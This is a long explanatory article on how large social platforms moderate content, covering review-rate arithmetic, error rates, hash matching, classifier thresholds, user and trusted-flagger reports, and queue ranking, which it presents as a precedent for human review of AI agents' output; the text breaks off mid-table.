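# Social media content moderation as a precedent for human review of a tiny share of an enormous volume

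## Working out how much people can review

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks a website's rules or the law and acting on it. Any service that lets the public post needs some of it. The biggest ones (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, formerly Twitter) moderate posts, comments, photos, videos, advertisements, things for sale and whole accounts. Their rules cover nudity, threats, hate speech, bullying, fraud and drug sales, among other things. Much of the work is more routine than the public argument about free speech suggests. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content that Facebook removed in the European Union in the first half of 2025, of which 10.9 million were spam. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has to publish the report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires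 large platforms to report their moderation, explain removals and offer appeals.

Platforms can do more than remove a post. Meta sorts its measures into "remove, reduce and inform". Reducing, or demoting, a post means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Facebook did this in the EU about 9 million times in those six months to posts it classed as fact-checked misinformation. Informing means attaching a label that gives context or a warning. Platforms can also stop a post from earning its author money, and they can restrict, suspend or close the account behind it. Over the same period, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, where it has about 264 million monthly users. Software closed all but 3.4 million of those accounts.

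### The stages of an item

After somebody posts an item, software screens it without a person looking at it. Meta describes three main tools for this. Rate limits cap how fast one account can act, which stops many bots. Matching software compares a picture, video, text or link with a store of content that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers, which are AI models trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimate how likely an item is to break a given rule. Unlike matching, they can catch content that Meta hasn't seen before.

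Software or a user may then flag the item, which means signaling in any way that it may break the rules. Some flagged items go into a queue, where they wait for a reviewer, usually in ranked order rather than order of arrival. In review, a person looks at the item and decides whether it breaks the rules. In model review, a language model does this instead. The platform then acts on the item or leaves it alone.

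Most items never get past screening, and software removes many without human review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the common arrangement, which uses two score thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those that score below the lower one. People review the posts in between, where the software is least certain and human review is most likely to change the outcome. The number of reviewers limits how wide that band can be.

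The share of moderation that falls to people varies widely from rule to rule. Software alone made 81% of Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025, but the figure was 99% for spam, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. It makes sense that the automated share is lower where context matters, since a threat and a joke between friends can use the same words. The 19% of removals that software did not make alone came to roughly 4.5 million over the six months, or about 25,000 a day, and presumably involved a person. Reviewers also check many posts that turn out to be fine, so their workload was larger.

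### Two kinds of mistake

A moderation system can remove a harmless item or leave up one that breaks the rules. Suppose people post 100,000 items, 300 of them break the rules, and software removes 500.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Did not break the rules | 300 | 99,400 | 99,700 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The 300 harmless items that the software removed are wrongful removals, or false positives. The 100 rule-breaking items that it left up are missed violations, or false negatives. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, here 200 of 500, or 40%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software removed, here 200 of 300, or 67%. Both terms apply to flagging in the same way, with "flagged" in place of "removed". A higher threshold for removal usually raises precision and lowers recall, because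 the software then removes only the items it rates most likely to break the rules.

This imaginary software is right about 99.6% of all items, but three in five of its removals are wrong. Harmless items outnumber the others by more than 300 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many wrongful removals. That ratio is realistic for a single rule. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful.

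A platform's error rate therefore depends heavily on what it divides its mistakes by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The same report put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on the two platforms. The second figure describes the same mistakes but sounds far better, even though 0.1% of hundreds of billions of items a quarter would still be at least 200 million wrongful removals. Neither figure measures recall, because neither counts missed violations.

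### From volunteers to contractors

Lykouris and Weng note that human reviewers used to monitor all the exchanges on the web forums of the 2000s. These reviewers were often volunteers, regular members whom administrators trusted to delete posts and ban troublemakers. Some large services still rely on such volunteers.

The commercial platforms outgrew the method and turned to outsourcing companies, which hired full-time reviewers, many of them in countries with lower wages such as India and the Philippines. After 2017 these reviewers numbered many thousands. By the spring of 2023 Facebook alone had about 15,000, which was still few compared with the number of posts.

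### The sum

The review rate is the share of all items that a person reviews. A ceiling for it takes one line of arithmetic:

review rate = (reviewers × decisions per hour × hours per day) ÷ (posts per day × reviews per post)

Lykouris and Weng, citing Meta's page on its Community Standards, report 60 billion Facebook posts a month in April to June 2023, along with the 15,000 reviewers. These figures are now historical, but they are unusual in including both a volume and a staff count. Sixty billion posts a month is about 2 billion a day, or 133,000 for each reviewer. To read that share in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer would have to get through more than four posts a second.

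A real reviewer is much slower. In their audit of hate speech on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues assume 100 decisions an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Over eight hours that makes 800 decisions, the top of the range of 600 to 800 items a day that they cite for working moderators. If all 15,000 reviewers kept up this pace every day of the year, they could make 12 million decisions a day. At one decision per post, that is 0.6% of what people posted. Tonneau and colleagues also assume that three reviewers look at each post, to guard against individual error, in which case the same staff would cover 4 million posts a day, or 0.2%.

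Both results overstate the platform's capacity because they assume reviewers work 365 days a year. With weekends, holidays and sick leave, a full-time employee might work 220 days, which lowers 0.6% to about 0.36%, before any allowance for training or breaks. The 60 billion figure may also be off, or some decisions may take only a few seconds, but even if reviewers worked three times as fast as assumed, the ceiling would still be under 2%. To read every post once at the assumed pace, Facebook would have needed 2.5 million reviewers on duty each day, about 167 times as many as it had.

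More recent numbers are vaguer but give a similar result. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reports only "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram together. That means at least 200 billion a quarter, or about 2.2 billion a day. In August 2025, Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the official EU languages, plus about 4,600 around the world who handle material such as nudity, where language hardly matters. At the assumed pace, these roughly 12,500 people could make 10 million decisions a day, enough to cover just under 0.5% of that daily content.

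That count leaves out reviewers for languages such as Hindi and Arabic and some of those who work in English. Meta also says that about 40,000 people work on safety and security, but not how many of them review posts. If all 40,000 dropped their other duties and reviewed posts every day, they would make 32 million decisions a day, or 1.5% of the lowest plausible volume. The true rate must be well below that, and it has probably fallen since. Meta's count for the EU was down to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing about half of the company's content review by June.

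An average over the whole platform also hides how unevenly reviewers' time is divided among languages. In August 2025 Meta had 635 reviewers for German, or one for about every 58,000 monthly Facebook users in Germany and Austria. It had 23 for Danish, or one for every 191,000 users in Denmark. These reviewers also cover Instagram, so their actual loads are heavier. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. Spare time among the German reviewers can't be used on a Danish post when the decision depends on what a phrase means.

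### Processed and reviewed

Platforms publish large counts of reports handled, notices processed and items actioned, but these are often not counts of posts that a person read. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) describes a message that Facebook showed to some users who had reported a post. It cited a high volume of reports and said "we weren't able to review your report this time". Facebook had received these reports, applied its criteria for what to send to a person, and closed them, so it had processed them in any ordinary sense even though no one had looked at them.

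Even when people do the reviewing, the number of cases can exceed the number of posts they review. Facebook received about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content from EU users in the first half of 2025. Meta says it reviews all such notices manually, but that it reapplies the original decision when a notice duplicates an earlier one. If forty people complain about the same video, all forty notices count as manually reviewed, though a reviewer may have watched the video only once.

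The number of reviews also overstates the number of posts reviewed, because one post can be reviewed several times. Suppose a user reports a photo and a reviewer leaves it up. The user asks for another review, and a second reviewer takes it down. The photo's owner appeals, which leads to a third review, and some weeks later an auditor checking a random sample of decisions reviews it a fourth time. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed content in the EU in those six months, and another 1.94 million from people who disputed decisions on content they had reported, though people may not have handled all of them. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers, and has people label samples of its classifiers' output to check their accuracy. If the average reviewed post took one and a half decisions, the 12 million decisions a day from 2023 would have covered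 8 million posts, and the ceiling would drop from 0.6% to 0.4%.

Once a reviewer has ruled against an image, matching software can remove every later copy, so one person's decision may apply to thousands of posts that no person opens. This is a large part of how a small staff can have any effect. Matching also spreads a reviewer's mistakes just as widely, and it doesn't help with posts that don't resemble images already ruled against.

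People may see more than 1% of the violations even if they review less than 1% of posts. The share of violations that reach a reviewer, called coverage, equals the review rate only if reviewers pick posts at random. *HateDay* (2024), a study of a representative day of tweets, simulated having detection software pick them instead. If people reviewed the 1% of tweets that the software flagged, they would catch 20 to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages, compared with an expected 1% if they picked at random. To catch more than 80%, they would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets. A staff of the size calculated above could not come near that, so the number of violations reviewers catch depends mostly on how well the platform chooses the posts they review.

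Companies that run AI services are in the same position. Chatbots, and agents that carry out long tasks for users, produce far more text and actions than any staff could read, so software has to pick out the few that a person will see. Each review may well take longer, too. If the record of an agent's work took six minutes to check instead of the 36 seconds allowed for a post, 15,000 reviewers would check 1.2 million records a day. Social platforms have worked under this constraint for years, while regulators have demanded figures and outside researchers have tested some of the results. Their experience is evidence about what human review can do when people read almost none of the material.

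## Choosing which posts get attention: automated filters and user reports

Posts reach reviewers when software flags them or users report them. On Facebook, both kinds of flag go to the same review teams, but software and users flag different posts. Filters can check every post, including those almost nobody sees, but they detect violations by their resemblance to past ones. Users can understand the context of a post, such as what a remark means between two people at the same school, but they report it only if it bothers them enough.

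### Matching known material

Matching software looks for copies of material that reviewers have already ruled against. It compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that a formula computes from each file, rather than the files themselves.

With an exact hash, the same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. False matches practically never happen, but people can easily evade detection by cropping the picture or saving it again at lower quality.

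Perceptual hashes avoid this problem by recording roughly how a picture looks. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, removes the color, and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right. That gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing the picture changes only a few of them. The software counts the positions where two hashes differ and treats the pictures as a match if the count is no higher than a chosen limit, such as ten.

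Raising the limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. If the ones and zeros in the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were as random as coin flips, two fingerprints would differ in 32 positions on average, and about one pair in 100 million would differ in ten or fewer. A platform that compared a billion uploads with a million stored fingerprints would make a quadrillion comparisons and get about 10 million false matches. Longer fingerprints prevent most of these, but real pictures are more alike than coin flips would suggest (such as screenshots of text on a white background), so someone has to test where to set the limit.

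Platforms also share fingerprints with each other. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members submit perceptual hashes of terrorist images and videos that other members can use to block the same material. The database first covered Islamic State propaganda and expanded after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Sharing lets small companies benefit from large companies' reviewers, but it also spreads those reviewers' errors. Other errors come from the method itself, because a video of an atrocity has the same fingerprint whether the killers post it as propaganda or a witness posts it as evidence. Human rights groups wrote to the forum in 2020 about removals of evidence of war crimes.

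Matching cannot catch new material. A video is not in the database until somebody has found it, ruled against it and added it, and by then people have watched it. Matching therefore works best where the same files circulate for years, and is nearly useless against insults, because people mostly write new ones.

### Scoring new material

Platforms use classifiers for posts that don't match a known post. Engineers start with a large set of posts that reviewers have labeled as either breaking the rule or not. The model gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and training gradually adjusts the model's settings to move the score closer to the label. After enough examples, the model can give a useful score to a post outside the set. Meta says Facebook's classifiers work on links, text, images, audio and video.

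A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation only if the engineers have calibrated the model, meaning they have checked that about nine in ten of the posts scoring around 0.9 break the rule. Calibration becomes less accurate as slang changes, a war starts, or the company rewrites its rules. A year later, only about seven in ten of the posts scoring around 0.9 may break the rule.

Most of the filters' weaknesses come from how they are trained. If reviewers were too harsh on some group's way of talking, the model will reproduce that bias. A new slur scores low until enough reviewers have labeled posts that contain it. Engineers also have little to train on for languages with little written material online. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) raise this problem for the European Union, where platforms don't even have to disclose the language of the posts they act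 on.

### Where to put the two thresholds

A score has no effect until the platform ties actions to it, usually by setting two thresholds and sending posts that score between them to human review. Simple algebra shows where to set the thresholds.

Let *p* be the chance that a post breaks the rule. Say that a missed violation does harm *M*, a wrongful removal does harm *R*, and a review costs *C* in reviewers' time. Leaving the post up then costs *p* × *M* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *R*. If reviewers always decide correctly, a review is worth its price only when *C* is smaller than both, which means when

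*C* ÷ *M* < *p* < 1 − *C* ÷ *R*

If a review costs 1 unit, a missed violation does 5 units of harm and a wrongful removal does 10, software should ignore posts with a probability of violation below 0.2, remove those above 0.9 and send the rest to reviewers. If a shortage of reviewers doubles the cost of a review, the thresholds move to 0.4 and 0.8. When a review costs about 3.3 units, the thresholds meet at 0.67 and no posts go to reviewers. A shortage of reviewers therefore leads software to remove more posts without human review and to leave up more doubtful ones.

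The formula also explains why one platform needs different thresholds for different rules. Missing a credible death threat could be so harmful that the lower threshold drops nearly to zero, and people should then read many posts that are probably jokes. With spam, neither mistake does much harm, so there may be no reason for a middle band. Facebook's EU removals fit this pattern, with a very high automated share for spam and a low one for violence and incitement. But there are no agreed values for *M* and *R*, and reviewers also make mistakes, so platforms set real thresholds more by testing and debate than by calculation.

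Platforms also automate milder measures than removal, such as demotion. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 496,991 posts in the EU for nudity and sexual activity, and Meta attributes all of those demotions to automation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes language models that take posts out of the review queue when they classify them as harmless with very high confidence. This gives reviewers more time for posts that are more likely to break the rules, but some flagged posts leave the queue before anyone has read them.

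### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that people post a billion items a day and that 0.3% of them, or 3 million, break a certain rule. The classifier for that rule has 90% recall and wrongly flags only 1% of the posts that don't break it. It correctly flags 2.7 million posts, but 1% of the other 997 million is 9.97 million, so its precision is 21%, with almost four wrong flags for every right one.

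The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Its bottom two rows use invented but plausible rates. The first of these rows assumes 60% recall with 0.05% of harmless posts flagged, and the second assumes 30% recall with 0.005% flagged.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Violations not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,700,000 | 9,970,000 | 21% | 300,000 |
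| Middle | 1,800,000 | 498,500 | 78% | 1,200,000 |
| High | 900,000 | 49,850 | 95% | 2,100,000 |

No single threshold is enough. Removing all posts above the low threshold would take down 10 million harmless posts a day, while removing only those above the high one would leave up 70% of the violations. If software removed posts above the high threshold and people reviewed those between the two, reviewers would have 11.7 million posts to check each day. At 800 decisions per reviewer, enforcing this one rule would require about 14,650 people on duty every day, nearly all the reviewers Facebook had in 2023.

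If the platform sends people only the posts scoring between middle and high, the band shrinks to 1.35 million posts, which about 1,700 reviewers could handle. Two-thirds of the posts they reviewed would break the rule, up from 15%. But coverage would fall from 60% to 30%, and the 900,000 violations scoring between low and middle would stay up each day unless somebody reported them. A manager who looked only at the share of reviews that end in a removal would think this system was better.

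If 3% of posts broke the rule instead of 0.3%, the same classifier would have 74% precision at the low threshold. Platforms therefore have a reason to use a lower threshold where violations are common, such as on accounts with earlier offenses, and a higher one elsewhere.

### How much software decides

On some platforms, software now makes nearly all the removals. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and Social Media Today reports, from TikTok's own figures, that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review. That leaves about 7 million items for people, or about 38,000 a day. The total covers videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and comments, which TikTok had not counted before, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. It therefore can't be compared with earlier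 totals, and a large number of short comments may well have raised the automated share.

TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If that rate holds for all of them, about 2.5 million were wrong in six months. The figure's reliability depends on who confirmed the decisions and how. Checking a random sample would give good evidence, but counting only successful appeals as errors would miss wrongful removals that the author never contested. TikTok's worldwide figures for the last quarter of 2025 look a little worse. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says the company removed 175 million videos, about 0.5% of uploads, and later reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8% of the removals. Automation took down 153 million of the 175 million. There were presumably other wrongful removals that nobody reviewed.

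The DSA makes it possible, in principle, to compare companies. Whenever a platform restricts a user's content in the EU, it has to send a public database a "statement of reasons" that records whether software found the item and whether software made the decision. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in six months, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That share is lower than TikTok's, but other social networks do not necessarily rely more on people. Unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most common violations in the database, so shopping sites must account for a good part of the total.

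Papaevangelou and Votta analyzed 439 million statements that eight large social networks filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the vast majority of decisions were automatic, although TikTok filed more than half of the statements and so strongly affects the total. Automation was associated with faster decisions. When people rather than software had found a video, TikTok's decisions in France took a median of more than 30 days, and YouTube's sometimes took more than 100. Software is certainly faster, but part of the gap may arise because people get the harder cases and those that depend on national law.

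It is unclear how reliable the database is. X told the Commission that people made 99% of its decisions and that it acted on every post the day it appeared. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and call this implausible, since X mostly reported acting against deepfakes, which are hard to spot by hand in large numbers. They also found about 12,000 TikTok statements that dated the decision before the video's publication. In about 41% of recent statements, averaged across platforms, the platform gave as its reason a catch-all category that could cover anything from nudity to age limits.

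The Commission tried to fix this with common templates that took effect in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements from the following six months with the platforms' reports and still found discrepancies. Earlier researchers had found that Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports but filed statements that contradicted this. Because the statements don't identify the posts, outsiders can count the decisions but can't check them.

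All of these shares also leave out the most common decision, which is to leave a post up. If TikTok removes 0.5% of uploads, the other 99.5% stay up, and software alone decides nearly all of those cases. When they are included, software makes well over 99% of the decisions on any large platform.

### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

Until January 2025, Meta's filters searched for violations of any rule. That month Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that they would concentrate on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported a post, and the remaining filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this was a trade-off and that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

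His reason was the number of wrongful removals. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the admission and mentioned reports from the same week that Meta was heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content by mistake (EFF, 2025).

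Meta then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many errors. It raised thresholds, fed extra signals into some classifiers, and in some cases required more than one layer of review before a removal. Removals fell sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million in the same quarter of 2024, and on 5.1 million for bullying, down from 7.9 million. Some of that drop may have come before January, and some of it reflects looser rules rather than missed violations, because Meta rewrote its policy on hateful conduct at the same time.

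Wrongful removals fell too. Meta says that it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the weekly reduction at more than 75%. These figures count mistakes, and as Social Media Today objected, a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment doesn't improve. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test. It rose from between 80 and 90% in December 2024 to just over 90% on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, so the share of removals that were wrong at best halved. If the United States was like the rest of the world, a 75% fall in the number of mistakes means that Meta also removed at most half as much as before. Accuracy probably improved, but removing less accounts for a good part of the drop in mistakes. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on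 Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

Meta tracks how much rule-breaking content users see by measuring prevalence, the estimated share of content views that were views of violations. For most rules, prevalence hardly changed. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Prevalence changed more for violent and graphic content.

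| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to the detection software |
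| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share of views roughly tripled in a year and a half. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of that rise came from the change in thresholds, because both the method of measurement and the events in the news changed during 2025. But Meta attributed part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, and when it adjusted its detection software later that year, the figure fell by about a fifth. So filter settings do affect what people see, at least for this kind of content.

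Bullying removals fell by a third, but prevalence barely rose. One explanation is that Meta's filters had been removing many harmless or trivial posts, as Zuckerberg claimed. Another is that prevalence counts views, so thousands of cruel comments, each read by ten classmates, could stay up without changing its second decimal place. Both are probably true to some extent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who worked on online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that he was more worried about the move to user reports for self-harm, bullying and harassment than about the end of Meta's fact-checking program, which got most of the attention.

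Another drawback of controlling the filters centrally is that one fault can affect everybody, which a single reviewer's mistakes could not. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes as a very brief period.

### Reports from users

Meta now depends on reports to find the violations it no longer searches for. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, considers user reports generally less reliable than automated enforcement, because they depend on each person's judgment and people use the reporting tools inconsistently. Facebook publishes good figures for one kind of report, the notices of allegedly illegal content that people in the EU can send under the DSA. A reviewer first checks the post against Facebook's rules and removes it everywhere if it breaks them. If it doesn't, the reviewer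 considers whether it is illegal, and if it is, Facebook may block it only in the country concerned.

Of the 654,000 notices that users sent in the first half of 2025, 19% led to a removal or a block. The rate was 35% for intellectual property and 16% for defamation. The overall rate is about the same as the precision of the imaginary classifier at its low threshold. A notice is a weak signal of a violation, but far better than chance. If something like 0.3% of posts break a rule, picking posts at random would find one violation in 333, compared with about one in five for these notices. The comparison is rough, because Facebook counts each notice separately and a single post can draw hundreds.

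Some of the failed notices are mistakes, and some come from people who report a post because they dislike it. Others ask for a decision that a reviewer can't make. To settle a defamation complaint, for example, the reviewer may need to know whether a builder really disappeared with a customer's deposit. Trujillo and colleagues cite research on the burden the procedure places on users, who are asked to say which kind of illegal content they have found, though most have no legal training.

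When many people report the same post, the number of reports reflects how many people saw it as well as how bad it is. Meta reapplies its first decision to repeated notices, which saves a great deal of time, but if the first reviewer was wrong, everyone who complains later gets the same wrong answer.

People can also report posts in bad faith, alone or in groups. If a platform acts on the number of reports alone, a few hundred opponents working together can silence an account that has broken no rule. Having reviewers judge the post itself, regardless of how many reports it has, removes most of that power. The group can still waste reviewers' time by reporting hundreds of different posts, because each needs at least one look.

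Some user reports are never read, such as those Facebook closed without review in 2023. Back then, a filter might still have caught the same post. Under the 2025 rules, if no one reads a report of bullying, the post may never be examined by either software or a person.

Reporting also has to be easy enough for people to bother. Meta describes its mechanism for notices as easily accessible from the post itself. But the European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta has not given users compliant ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta can reply in writing before the Commission decides, and a confirmed breach could cost it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). If the Commission is right, the number of notices understates how much illegal content users noticed.

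### Trusted flaggers

One remedy for poor reports is to give priority to those from experts. Under the DSA, national regulators can name organizations with relevant expertise as trusted flaggers, and platforms must handle their notices first. Facebook reported 401 such notices for the first half of 2025, of which 317 (79%) led to a removal, four times the rate for ordinary users' notices. Of the 401, 254 concerned fraud, and 220 of those led to a removal.

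The table leaves out 339 notices because a technical problem kept Meta from determining whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. None led to a removal or a restriction, and including them lowers the success rate to 43%. Expert organizations that were right about four in five of the other notices seem unlikely to have been wrong about all 339, so the technical problem may also have affected how Meta handled them.

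Priority doesn't appear to have made much difference to speed. The median time to act was 8.4 hours for trusted flaggers and 9.2 hours for everybody else. The larger limitation is how few notices trusted flaggers send. Ordinary users sent about 1,600 for every one in the trusted flaggers' table. These organizations have small budgets, and Trujillo and colleagues also mention a risk of over-removal, presumably because a platform may defer to a flagger with official standing. Trusted flaggers can add expertise on fraud or hate speech, but they can't monitor a whole platform.

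### How volunteer moderators use reports

There is little public evidence on how the companies' own reviewers handle user reports. Reddit is easier to study because volunteers run its communities. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 of these moderators, who together look after more than 400 communities. All but four used the site's moderation queue, which lists user reports and filter hits together. The filter hits come from Reddit's own spam detection and from AutoModerator, which applies rules that moderators write, such as "hold any post containing this phrase".

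Moderators disagreed about whether to review user reports or filter hits first. Some began with user reports because a person had been bothered by something real. Others began with filter hits because a filter may have hidden a perfectly good post, whose author has to wait for a moderator to release it. One respondent advised newcomers to put user reports first and then described doing the opposite. The disagreement makes sense because delay affects different people. A reported post normally stays visible and may go on harming readers, while a filtered post stays hidden, which hurts its author if the post is harmless.

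Several moderators used reports to find nearby violations that nobody had flagged. One, whose comparison of reports to smoke alarms gave the study its title, looked for clusters of reports, since several in one thread probably meant a bigger problem. Another would open the whole conversation after removing a comment, expecting to find more people breaking the same rule. Over 84% of the moderators said they at least sometimes left the queue to find context, usually the rest of the conversation or the poster's history. This takes time that a contractor who must make a decision every 36 seconds hardly has.

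The moderators also had complaints about user reports. Reddit groups several reasons for reporting spam under one label, which hides the specific reason the user chose. A few moderators wanted better ways to spot malicious reporting, such as data showing when the same people report together. The sample leans toward keen moderators because the researchers found them through forums about moderation. It also includes only English-speaking communities.

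### Harm that nobody reports

Reports can find only what an unwilling witness sees. A good deal of harm on social platforms has no such witness.

Some abuse happens in private. If an adult approaches a child through direct messages, the child is the only person who could report it, and may be frightened or ashamed, or may believe the adult is a friend. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

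Other harmful posts are welcome to everyone who sees them, so users are unlikely to report them. People who trade images of child abuse don't report each other. Meta counts over 2 million further reports from the same quarter about photos and videos of this kind that users had shared or passed on. Drug buyers want to find dealers, and members of extremist groups joined them for the propaganda. Posts that encourage self-harm or starvation can also have an appreciative audience, which is a strong reason to share Béjar's worry about waiting for complaints. Facebook still seems to remove such posts automatically, at least in the EU, where software alone made 68% of its removals for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first half of 2025.

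A third group of victims don't know that anything has happened. A convincing scam looks like a real offer until the victim has lost money. Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and says it took down 92% of them before anyone reported them. Covert propaganda is even harder for users to notice. Meta found an Iranian network in which fake political scientists posted and other accounts amplified their posts. Each post by itself would have looked like somebody's opinion. Investigators found the network by looking across accounts, which a user reading a single post can't do.

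Zuckerberg's division of labor fits these facts fairly well. It uses filters for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, where complaints are least likely, and relies on the people offended by insults to report them. It works less well for bullying that the victim is too scared to report. Neither filters nor reports help much with some other material. For example, a new video in a closed group of enthusiasts has no fingerprint on file, may resemble nothing in the training data, and offends nobody who can see it. Reviewers will find it only by luck or if the platform sets aside some of their time for unflagged posts.

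## Ranking the queue

Software and users flag far more posts than reviewers can read, so which posts get read depends largely on their order in the queue. Facebook's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta says too much of that time went to posts that did little harm or clearly broke no rule. *How We Review Content*, published in August 2020 by two managers at the company, King and Gotimer, describes a change from chronological order to ranking by software, which ranks posts reported by users together with posts flagged by software.

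### Severity, virality and likelihood

Meta ranks posts for review by three factors: severity (how much harm a post could do, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and likelihood (the chance that it breaks a rule). Meta doesn't give the factors' weights, but it says it prioritizes posts that could lead to harm offline, such as those about terrorism or suicide, and posts that are spreading fast. A nude photo in a group of twelve friends can therefore wait behind a possible suicide note, even if the software rates the photo as far more likely to break a rule.

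Ranking the queue puts people who report minor violations at a disadvantage. King and Gotimer said reviewers would be less likely to look at low-severity reports about posts that few people see or share. Ranking also gave reviewers more time for appeals and for training and checking the software.

According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, software routes each post to reviewers who know the language and the subject, and ranks the posts so that they see the most important ones first. A Danish post therefore competes mainly with other Danish posts. Two equally harmful posts in different languages can fare quite differently, because one may be near the top of a short queue and the other halfway down a long one.

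### Jobs, queues and reviewers

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), an unusually detailed paper by Facebook data scientists, describes a simulator that replays historical records of the company's review system to predict the effects of a change. Facebook needed the simulator because hiring or retraining reviewers is slow and hard to reverse. An ordinary experiment on part of the staff doesn't work well either, since each reviewer serves several queues and a change to one affects the others.

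The basic unit in QUEST is the job, a review task attached to a piece of content. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs, and a report about a whole page can create a separate job for each of several posts on it. A queue holds jobs of a similar kind, such as suspected hate speech from one country. Reviewers can take a job only if they have the right skills for it. They may decide that the content is harmless, act against it, or pass the job to someone else. Jobs for videos that need repeated checks go back into the queue and reopen later. Facebook's service agreements set upper limits on turnaround time, which runs from a job's entry into the queue to the decision.

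When a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses a segment (a group of queues), then a queue within it, and the job at the top of that queue. Reddit's volunteer moderators choose their own order. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found that some went to the queue, or left it, because of a phone notification or a message from another moderator.

If the queues themselves are ranked and reviewers always take the most important one first, a lower queue may get no attention, because the people who could work on it always find something in a higher one. Another method gives each group of queues a fixed share of reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated both methods for 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. Under the strict order, reviewers took A first, then B, then C. Under fixed shares, 60% of job requests went to A and C together and 40% to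 B. The strict order prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, since they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, fixed shares did better because valuable jobs in C no longer had to wait for B.

### Harm prevented per minute

QUEST compares jobs by review value, the harm a review should prevent relative to the time it takes. A simple version multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity and by the number of people still likely to see the post, then divides by the review time. The table applies this formula to three invented posts, with severity rated from 1 to 10.

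| Post | Chance of violation | Severity | Further views expected | Review time | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude photo in a small group | 95% | 1 | 200 | 20 seconds | 190 | 9.5 |
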